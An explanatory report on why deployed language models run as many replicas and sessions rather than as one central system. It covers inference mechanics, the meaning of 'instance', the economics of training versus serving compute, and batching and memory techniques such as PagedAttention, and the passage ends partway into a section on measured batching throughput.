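# Why deployed AI runs as many instances of one model rather than as a single central system

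## What an instance is and what a single central system would be

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar services. A model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers set by training. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly, like any other file. A company offering a model to the public loads the same weights onto many separate groups of chips, usually in several data centres, and each group handles many unrelated conversations at once. No single machine or process serves all users. A request for a recipe in Lagos and a programmer's question in Oslo may both go to "the same AI", but the two conversations normally share only the weights and the company that runs them.

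This arrangement follows largely from costs and physical limits. Training a model costs far more than copying it, each chip has limited memory, and chips in different places exchange data slowly. It is less certain that the arrangement will last, since companies already run teams of AI agents on a single task, and models may eventually keep learning after release.

### One request from arrival to answer

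Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Suppose a user asks a chat service to continue a story that begins "She sat by the river bank". The company's software first combines the request with other material into one long text. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this text begins with the company's hidden instructions, followed by descriptions of any tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions, and the conversation so far. This text and whatever the model then writes make up the context. The software splits the context into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the model reads and writes only tokens.

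A router then picks a group of chips. OpenAI's router takes into account how busy the machines are. It also uses a short numerical fingerprint of the opening tokens, so requests that begin alike tend to go to the same machine.

On those chips, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes three more vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* explains them using the phrase "river bank". The query represents what a token needs from the text around it, the key what the token represents, and the value the information it can pass on. Comparing the query of "bank" with the keys of the tokens before it gives "river" a high score, so the value of "river" shifts the meaning of "bank" towards water and away from money. The whole input is available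 from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel, in a phase engineers call prefill. Prefill ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token from these probabilities.

The rest of the answer comes more slowly. The drawn token joins the context and goes through all the layers, which yields the probabilities for the next token, and this repeats until the answer ends. In this second phase, called decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the chips cannot work on them in parallel. The chips store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), so for each new token they compute only that token's keys and values instead of recomputing those of the entire text.

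The KV cache takes up a good deal of memory. Gschwind, in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, gives its size as

S × H × D × L × T,

where S is the number of tokens in the context, H the number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer), D the length of each head's vectors, L the number of layers and T the number of bytes per stored number. The formula counts one set of vectors, so keys and values together take twice as much. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta: 8 heads, vectors of 128 numbers, 80 layers. At two bytes per number that works out at about 330 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a context of 10,000 tokens, all of it in the memory of particular chips and all of it for one conversation.

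Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights. The machine may keep the KV cache for a while in case the user writes again. A follow-up message is sent with the whole earlier conversation, and if it reaches the same machine while the cache is still there, the chips process only the new part. Otherwise, prefill starts again from the first token. OpenAI charges as little as a twentieth of the normal price for reused tokens.

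### Three things called an instance

People use the word "instance" for at least three different things. Sometimes they mean the model version on offer, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which is a set of weights with a public name. (One name can cover more than one set. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that GPT-5 can send successive messages in a conversation to different internal models.) Engineers often mean a replica, which is one complete loaded copy of the weights together with the chips that jointly run it. In everyday talk of "millions of instances", the word usually refers to sessions. A session is one running conversation or agent task with its own context, and an agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. Li and Bye (2026) count agents as continuously running sessions in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. A replica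 serves many sessions at once, and a session can pass through many replicas.

A series of faults at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showed the difference between a model's weights, the replicas that run it and the sessions users have with it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that the company ran Claude on three makes of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and that its models were too large for one chip, so it had to split them across tens of chips or more. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A separate misconfiguration,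 on TPU servers only, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Nobody had altered the weights, and everyone who chose Sonnet 4 was using the same version. The faults were in particular replicas and affected only the sessions that passed through them.

Some cases are less clear, such as a conversation that a user leaves in the evening and resumes the next day. On its newer models, OpenAI guarantees a cached context for 30 minutes by default, or for 12 hours at a higher price, and the cache exists only on individual machines. By morning the cache may well be gone, and the router may choose chips in another region. The new replica then has only the transcript and runs prefill over it. For engineering purposes, this is still the same session. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, the same weights applied to the same text produce the same keys and values, apart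 from tiny rounding differences.

However, if the company has replaced the model overnight, the new model can't use the old keys and values, because they work only with the weights that computed them. Beckmann and Butlin take an example from research on Claude's internal workings. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would receive those two words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end on "habit" instead. Similarly, the new version continues the session from its text, with a new internal state.

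A replica processes many sessions together in each step to reduce costs, so two users in the same batch share the weights, the chips and the moment of computation. They do not share a context, because each session has its own KV cache and attention in one session uses only that session's keys and values. The two users therefore have separate sessions on one replica. The separation is not quite perfect in practice. One bug that Anthropic traced gave completely wrong results only at certain batch sizes, so the number of requests in a batch could affect someone's answer, though none of the other users' text entered that person's session.

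When an agent starts a sub-agent, it opens a new session with its own context. The first agent puts instructions into that context and gets a report back. An agent with three sub-agents therefore makes four sessions, whether they run on one replica or four, even if the user sees only one assistant.

The same facts raise a question about identity. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers four candidates for what a user is addressing. He rejects the model, because it is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts, and the hardware, because one conversation can move between machines and each machine serves many conversations. He also rejects the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation whatever the hardware, because it ends if the service switches models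 midway. He settles on the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before, which is close to what this report calls a session. Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, thinks that nothing persists, a position that Keeling and Street (2026) call illusionism. If one step runs in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, he argues, the transcript is no more than the notes one doctor leaves for another. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers him with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which is real even though it is spread over many servers. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that attention carries far more from one token to the next than the transcript does. For the same reason, they disagree with Chalmers and hold that a change of model brings a new mind, if there are minds here at all. Congdon doubts that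 threads have much unity, since he would expect coherent text even from two models taking turns token by token. They all agree about how the servers work but disagree about how much has to carry over for something to count as the same thing.

### Four ways to be single

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. He added that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and might contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. The term therefore describes who has final authority, and a singleton could run on any number of computers. A company that runs millions of sessions is not a singleton as long as governments and rivals can still obstruct it.

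In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent that improves itself. He proposed thinking of it as a large collection of services that carry out bounded tasks, while separate development systems build and upgrade them. Part of this has held up, since a model that answers a request and then stops looks much like one of his services. He also thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get very different skills. That view has held up less well, since today's models use the same weights to translate, write code and hold conversations.

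Bostrom was writing about control, while Drexler was writing mostly about how AI systems learn and how their parts fit together. "Single" can mean four things here, and a system may be single in one sense but not in the others.

A single central system could be one joint computation, in which work under way for any user can affect work under way for any other. The chips within one replica do compute jointly, because they have to combine their partial results for every token. But two replicas answering two users don't need to exchange anything, and a service with a thousand replicas runs a thousand separate computations.

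A single central system could have one shared memory that every session reads and writes, so that something a user in Lagos mentions at noon is available to a session in Oslo a minute later. Sessions of a deployed model all read the same weights, but none of them writes to the weights. KV caches change constantly, but each belongs to a particular stretch of text. Sessions that open with identical instructions can reuse the same cached keys and values, though OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* describes the same rule for separate subscriptions to its cloud. Sharing is limited because someone who submits guesses and watches which ones count as cached could learn that another user of the same application had sent the same text. OpenAI's documentation explains how developers can keep their customers' caches apart. Some chat products also carry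 notes from one of a user's conversations to the next, but they do not share those notes with other users.

A third possibility is a single learning process. Drexler expected this kind of unity and used self-driving cars as his example. The cars act separately, but the manufacturer pools the data they record, and one central training effort improves them all. N cars gather a given amount of experience in about 1/N of the time one car would need, and each bears 1/N of the cost of training. The improved skills then reach every car "at the cost of a software download". Language models follow this scheme only in part. A company may train its next version on records of how people used the last one, and all replicas of the new version then benefit. But this happens between releases. While a version is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, and nothing one user teaches it in conversation reaches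 another.

Today's services usually have one controlling owner. The same company decides which weights run, on which chips and under what standing instructions, and it can change any of these for everybody. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic withdrew the offending code for one model after another within days of finding the problem. For Sonnet 4 it did so as a precaution, without having reproduced the bug there. Such changes do not always reach every platform at once. When Anthropic published its account, the fix for the routing error was running on its own platforms and Google's cloud but had not fully reached Amazon's. Models with freely downloadable weights are the exception, because their developers cannot recall or alter the copies that other people run.

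The AI industry is highly centralised in the sense people use for cloud computing, because most requests to the large chat services go to big data centres owned by a handful of companies. This is separate from whether AI runs as a single system. One data centre can house many replicas that never exchange data, and a joint computation could in principle span several data centres if the links between them were fast enough. Location is also a poor guide to who controls the computation. A phone maker that can update the model on every handset it has sold controls computation spread across the world, while two hospitals that rent neighbouring racks to run downloaded weights each control their own copy.

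## How one training run pays for many copies

A company that offers a model pays to develop the weights, to copy them onto chips and to keep those chips running. Development costs the same however many people go on to use the model. Copying costs almost nothing: at two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B is a file of 140 gigabytes, and a ten-gigabit link can carry it in about two minutes. Running the model costs money with every request, because each token takes up time on a replica's chips. If development costs F, a request costs v in chip time, and the model answers n requests before its successor arrives, the average cost of a request is

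F/n + v.

F/n shrinks as use grows, so the company gains by putting one expensive model in front of as many users as it can find. (v also falls when a replica has many sessions to work on at once.)

Human skills don't spread this way. A hospital that needs a hundred surgeons has to find a hundred people who have each spent years in training, and the hundredth cost about as much to train as the first. Lecturers and textbooks can reach many students, but every student still has to do the learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calls the contrasting property of AI models "train-once-deploy-many". It argues that this property justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while a replica needs only a few dozen. At 30 GPUs per replica, a cluster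 of 30,000 could hold a thousand replicas of the model it had just trained. People do last longer, though. A surgeon may practise for thirty years, whereas GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, by the reckoning of Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*

F also includes compute spent on research and development beyond the run that produces the final weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that the final runs for the models it released took only 9.6% of this. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they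 went public. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure relies on a rough estimate for one video model. All R&D compute spending belongs in F because a failed experiment costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model that follows. It also explains why a rival that learns which ideas worked may be able to match a model for a fraction of the original cost.

### Epoch AI's model of training and copying

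In 2025, Epoch AI expressed the argument as a short mathematical model. Let T be the compute used to train an AI model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the useful work it produces, such as lines of code of a certain quality.

Epoch first assumes that output grows in proportion to inference compute. Twice as many replicas of the same model do twice as much work, so

f(T, I) = g(T) · I,

where g(T) is the amount of work a model with training compute T gets out of each unit of inference compute.

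Epoch then assumes that developers can trade training against inference. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and so pay more at the start for cheaper answers later. They can also go the other way and let a model reason step by step, or make many attempts and pick the best, which gets better results from the same training but makes every answer dearer. In symbols,

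f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

If a developer cuts training compute by a factor of x, inference compute has to rise by a factor of x^c to keep output the same. A model with a tenth of the training compute therefore needs ten times the inference compute if c = 1, and about three times as much if c = 0.5.

The two assumptions settle the form of f. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c), and by the first assumption this equals g(1) · I · T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Epoch's earlier work on the trade-off suggested that c is somewhere around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and at that value output quadruples. Epoch's example starts from a developer that spends 10^26 arithmetic operations on training and the same on inference:

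| What the developer does (c = 1) | Training compute (10^26 operations) | Inference compute (10^26 operations) | Total | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Runs twice as many replicas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Doubles the training instead | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Does both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Any c above zero gives increasing returns to scale, so output grows faster than inputs. At c = 0.5, doubling all inputs still multiplies output by 2.8. Economists have long made a similar case for human economies, where a larger population includes more researchers and everyone can use what they discover. AI developers also benefit from discoveries, and they can copy the trained model that does the work.

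For a fixed total of compute, I · T^c is largest when T = c · I, so at c = 1 a developer should use as much compute to train a model as to run it over its lifetime. A developer that expects more users should also use more compute for training.

### How far the assumptions hold

Twice as many replicas do twice as much work if the jobs are separate, as when two customers want two contracts translated. A single job is harder to divide. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that, even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Epoch's first assumption therefore suits a public chat service much better than a laboratory with one problem to solve.

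Adding replicas can also cost more than the formula implies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic usually contracts for chips 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to pay even if the seats are empty. Much of v is therefore also fixed in the short run, even when a replica is idle and earns nothing. Having too little capacity is expensive as well. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which according to its filing cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million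 became a loss. Between the two quarters, revenue rose 47% and compute costs rose 77%.

In practice, developers can trade training compute against inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, even when they combine several techniques. Beyond that range, more of one no longer makes up for less of the other. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase as long as the trade-off works within some range of T/I, the ratio of training to inference compute. Suppose c = 1 and the trade-off works for T/I between 0.1 and 10. A developer starts with 10 units of training compute and 10 of inference compute, and we call the output 1. Raising inference compute to 100 units raises output to 10. The trade-off means that 100 units of training compute and 10 of inference compute would produce the same output. Raising inference compute from 10 to 100 units then raises output to 100. Both kinds of compute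 have grown tenfold and output has grown a hundredfold, while T/I has stayed within the range.

Output can't keep growing faster than the number of chips forever. Each token takes at least about one arithmetic operation to produce, and the computation per token would eventually have to fall below that. Epoch therefore caps T at the point beyond which more training doesn't meaningfully improve performance on the task. With this cap, returns increase for some unknown number of doublings.

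That number matters a great deal for Epoch's most dramatic use of the formula. Epoch imagines an economy in which AI makes chips and all the new chips are used for AI. A share q of the chip stock K does training and the rest makes more chips, so K grows at a rate of (1 − q) · K · T^c and training compute T grows at a rate of q · K. Every time K doubles, T roughly doubles too, which multiplies the percentage growth rate of K by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch calls this a toy model, in which chips never wear out and output always rises in step with the number of AI workers. It also counts every earlier training run in full, although developers sometimes start again from a new base model. Once T reaches its ceiling, the acceleration stops and K grows at a constant percentage rate.

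This calculation covers only the amount of work done, because Epoch sets prices aside. Buyers won't necessarily pay the old price for four times as much work. If output quadruples and the price halves, revenue only doubles, in line with the compute, and if the price drops to a quarter, revenue doesn't grow. Prices are falling fast. According to Epoch AI's summary of a September 2026 report that Emberson and Roodman wrote for it, the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A developer can still gain if cheaper answers bring in enough new uses, but the formula can't be used to predict whether they will.

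Rapid progress also leaves a model little time to earn back its development cost, F. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5. OpenAI's finances are public only for the company as a whole, so they counted everything it sold between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in December. They estimated revenue at about $6 billion and inference compute at about $4 billion, which left $2 billion before salaries, marketing and administration. (Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending over 2025 as a whole.) OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate of earning, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover the $5 billion, but GPT-5.2 came out after four. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model, and some of the work behind GPT-5 will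 also have gone into its successors. Still, on these estimates, the copies earned more than their inference compute cost, but not enough to pay for development in those four months.

### Why heavy use favours smaller models

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out how to get the best possible model from a fixed training budget. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla rule after a model they trained to test it, was roughly 20 tokens of training text for every weight. The rule takes no account of what happens after training. Sardana and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and inference about two, so the lifetime total is

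6 · N · D + 2 · N · U,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and U the number of tokens the model will process for its users. A smaller N makes both terms smaller, and the developer has to raise D to make up for the lost quality. If U is small, that isn't worth doing. If U is large, the saving on every token in use outweighs the longer training.

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a model with 13 billion weights and expects to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A model with 7 billion weights can reach the same quality if it trains on 2.1 times as much text. Training then takes about 13% more computation, but each token in use takes 46% less, and the total falls by 17%. Engineers call this over-training, which is slightly misleading because the extra training is excessive only if the developer never intends to run the model.

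Meta went much further in 2024, when it trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The leading closed developers generally don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training text, so outsiders can't calculate this ratio for them. But the incentive to train smaller models on more text has probably grown, because models that reason at length before answering process more tokens per question, which raises U. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts at a task and getting scores for them, also involves a lot of inference during training, and a smaller model needs less compute for those attempts. Distillation is another way to make a small, capable model, and some developers do it with a competitor's outputs. As Denain and Wu recount, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted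 more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

### Where the compute goes

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs in 2024 and about $4.5 billion on other research compute. Press reports cited by Sevilla and colleagues put its spending on inference and hosting that year at $2.4 billion. By these figures, roughly 7% of the total went to final training, 61% to other research and 32% to inference and hosting.

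Most other figures count training as part of research and development and separate out only inference. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending covers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports shortly before the end of the year, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. The two Chinese companies disclosed theirs in stock-market documents.

| Company and period | R&D compute, including training | Inference compute | Inference share |
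|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 32% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The two companies with the most customers spend the largest share on inference, as one would expect if development costs don't depend on the number of users. Z.ai had to pay for its research whether or not many people used the results.

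Inference's share of OpenAI's computing costs for 2025 depends on the figures used. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the year's inference costs at $8.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports of $16 billion in cloud spending, which would make inference about half. OpenAI's audited accounts point to a lower share. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists payments to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's suppliers, of $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, the accounting line that covers serving customers. On those payments alone, inference is a little over a third.

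These splits fit the formula's equal division of compute only loosely. In 2024, OpenAI spent about five times as much on inference as on final training runs, but only half as much on inference as on research and training together. That looks like too little training if T covers only final runs, and too much if T also includes experiments. Epoch defines T as the compute that goes into training the model. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation, since chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

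For 2026, total spending on compute is clearer than the share that went to serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Anthropic's figure covers more than serving customers, as Sacra notes, but it sets an upper limit on what serving them cost. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports compute costs of $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Even if all of that compute had served customers, it would have cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with about 60 cents in 2025. The limit rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, which included expensive short-term contracts.

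Inference may be a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute spending. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. These figures would put inference at under 30% of the total, but they come from different sources and may not cover the same costs.

The two categories are also getting harder to separate, because researchers now run large numbers of sessions themselves. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The chips running those agents are doing inference, even when the company books the cost as research.

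## How one copy of a model serves many users at once

The chip time v that a request uses depends heavily on how many other requests the replica is processing. During decode, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, or only some of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model. The arithmetic takes much less time, because each weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition per token. When a chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time.

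If several sessions need their next token at the same moment, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Engineers call this batching. Prefill gets the same benefit even with one user, because all the tokens of a long prompt can share one reading of the weights. Providers therefore charge more for output than for input. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15.

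### Latency and cost on a single chip

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the saving for the simplest case, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) running on one chip with short contexts. Let N be the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C its speed in arithmetic operations per second, and b the batch size.

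Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds. Each token needs about two operations per weight, so the arithmetic for b tokens takes 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time for a step:

token latency = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C ).

Each step gives every one of the b sessions a token. The chip time per token is therefore the latency divided by b:

chip time per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C ).

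With one session, the reading term is much the larger. Adding sessions leaves the latency unchanged and divides the cost among more tokens, so ten users get their answers as fast as one did, at a tenth of the cost each. This continues until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, when pN/B = 2Nb/C. Solving for b gives the critical batch size,

b* = pC/(2B).

N cancels out, so a large dense model has the same critical batch size as a small one. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights often doesn't change the critical batch size either, because p halves but many chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

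A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second and do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it takes 21.2 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A single user gets about 47 tokens a second. At that speed a million tokens take 5.9 hours and cost about $12, at the rent of $2 an hour that Erdil assumes. In the time it takes to read the weights once, the chip could do the arithmetic for about 303 tokens, one for each of 303 users. This number is called the critical batch size.

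| Sessions in the batch | Reading the weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0.07 | 47 | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 47 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 7 | 47 | $0.12 |
| 303 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 47 | $0.04 |
| 606 | 21.2 | 42.4 | 24 | $0.04 |

The 303rd user costs nothing extra and slows nobody down. From there on, each new user slows everyone and saves no money.

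These are the manufacturer's peak speeds. Erdil assumes that in practice a chip sustains about 75% of its bandwidth and 70% of its arithmetic, which raises the two costs to about $16 and 6 cents. The critical batch size hardly changes, because it depends on the ratio of the two speeds. In an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, also arrives at a batch size of about 300 for dense models on modern hardware.

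The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth could rise, and a chip with a higher ratio needs more simultaneous users to keep it busy. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Language models use much shorter numbers, so these figures don't translate directly into b*, but Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening.

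### What each session's context adds

The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache. Each session's cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read all of it at every step.

Memory runs out first. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the 70-billion-weight model leaves 10 of them free. At the 330 kilobytes per token given earlier for Llama 3 70B, that is enough for about 30,000 tokens of context in total. Three sessions of 10,000 tokens would fill it, and a batch of 303 would have room for only 100 tokens each. A single chip therefore can't achieve the 4-cent figure for conversations of ordinary length. *FlashAccel* (2026) reports a similar limit with a smaller model: one H100 running the full 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B could handle fewer than eight sessions.

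Spreading the model over several chips makes room for more caches, but the chips still have to read them. If each session has a context of L tokens and the cache takes k bytes per token, the reading time per token produced becomes

(pN/b + kL)/B.

A larger batch shrinks the first term but not the second. In the H100 example, reading the cache of a 10,000-token context takes about 1 millisecond, 14 times as long as the arithmetic for one token. The cache read alone costs 55 cents per million tokens, however many other users there are.

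With this model and this chip, reading the cache takes longer than doing the arithmetic once a context exceeds about 700 tokens. Beyond that length, no batch size keeps the arithmetic units fully busy, so the switch-over at b* disappears. Extra sessions still share each read of the weights, but each one also makes every step a little longer.

*HiKV* (2026) estimates the same shift for Llama 3 8B with long contexts, where the KV cache accounts for about 20% of memory traffic with one session and over 90% with 64. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth remains the limit on the attention calculation at any batch size.

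Model designers can reduce k. In Llama 3 70B, groups of query heads share one set of keys and values, so its cache has only 8 heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values instead. According to Erdil, this roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention but shrinks the cache so much that, with long contexts, arithmetic can become the bottleneck again. How far batching can go therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the chip.

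Erdil's full model includes cache reads, the time chips spend exchanging data, and an assumption that customers will pay more for faster answers. Under this model, the best arrangement for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits is a replica of seven H100s with a batch of 136, which gives each user 107 tokens a second at 27 cents per million tokens. The seven chips have 490 gigabytes of memory left after the weights, enough for about 11,000 tokens of context per session. The cost is about seven times the ideal 4 cents, partly because the provider chooses a smaller batch to answer faster.

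That result also relies on speculative decoding, which is another way to use idle arithmetic capacity. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Reading the large model's weights once can then yield several tokens for the same session. Erdil calculates that, for the 16-bit version of Llama 3 70B, this raises the speed from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost. It also lowers the best batch size from 127 to 73, so the model still needs to serve many users at once, but fewer than before.

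### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at different times and their answers differ in length, so a provider can't just collect 100 of them and run them together. Static batching, the oldest method, waits for a fixed number of requests and then runs them as one batch until the last answer is complete. Suppose four answers take 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens, but produces only 1,350. Any request that arrives after the batch starts has to wait for it to finish. Dynamic batching, as Gschwind describes it, starts a batch when it is full or when a time limit expires, whichever comes first. This shortens the wait at the start but still leaves places empty as the shorter answers finish.

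In 2022, Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues presented Orca, a serving system that can change the batch after every step. It removes a finished session immediately and can give its place to a waiting request at the next step. Engineers now call this continuous batching. In the example above, the 50-token answer's place becomes free at step 51, and the rest of the 1,000 steps leave room there for another 19 answers of the same length. Sessions in the batch can be at different points in their answers because each needs only its own cache and the shared weights.

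New requests cause some delay for other users because their prompts have to go through prefill first. A long prompt can occupy the chips while other users wait for their next token. Serving systems deal with this by splitting the prompt into chunks and processing them over several steps, or by running prefill on separate machines.

Continuous batching made memory harder to manage. A KV cache grows with every token, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that existing systems reserved one unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer allowed. In their measurements, only 20% to 38% of the memory set aside for caches held any tokens.

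Reserving cache space for the longest possible request limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. In one test setup, the 13 billion weights of the model OPT-13B took up 26 gigabytes of a 40-gigabyte chip and left 12 for caches, enough for about 15,700 tokens. If every request reserved space for the maximum of 2,048 tokens, only seven could run at once, even if most needed only a few hundred.

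PagedAttention is a solution based on how operating systems manage a computer's memory. It divides the memory for caches into small blocks. By default, each block holds the keys and values of 16 tokens. A session starts with just enough blocks for its prompt and gets another whenever the last one fills up. The blocks can lie anywhere in memory, because a table records where each session's blocks are and in what order. Each session wastes at most part of one block, and when it ends, other sessions can use its blocks.

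Looking up scattered blocks made the attention calculation 20% to 26% slower, but the larger batches more than made up for it. Kwon and colleagues built the method into a serving system called vLLM, which handled two to four times as many tokens per second as earlier systems at similar latency. With OPT-13B and conversations of realistic length, vLLM ran 4.3 times as many requests at once as a version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length. It ran 2.2 times as many as a version that was given the length of every answer in advance, which is information no real system would have. Kwon and colleagues wrote both versions themselves because Orca's code was not public. The gain depended on memory being scarce, and it was smaller for a 175-billion-weight model with plenty of spare memory and short conversations.

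When vLLM runs out of blocks, it pauses the requests that arrived last and removes their caches. It can copy a cache to the computer's ordinary memory and bring it back later, or discard it and run prefill again over the prompt and the tokens written so far.

The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) called PagedAttention an industry norm. Other researchers also allocated memory as needed, but in different ways. *vAttention* (2024), for example, gives each cache one continuous stretch of virtual memory, even though the physical memory behind it is in pieces, so programmers can use ordinary attention code without rewriting it for scattered blocks.

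### How throughput grows in practice

Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a modern serving system gains from batching in *SnowballCost*. They used vLLM to run a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on four A800 chips, and had it write fixed-length answers to between 1 and 64 requests at once. If sharing the chips didn't slow any request down, 64 requests would yield 64 times as many tokens per second as one.

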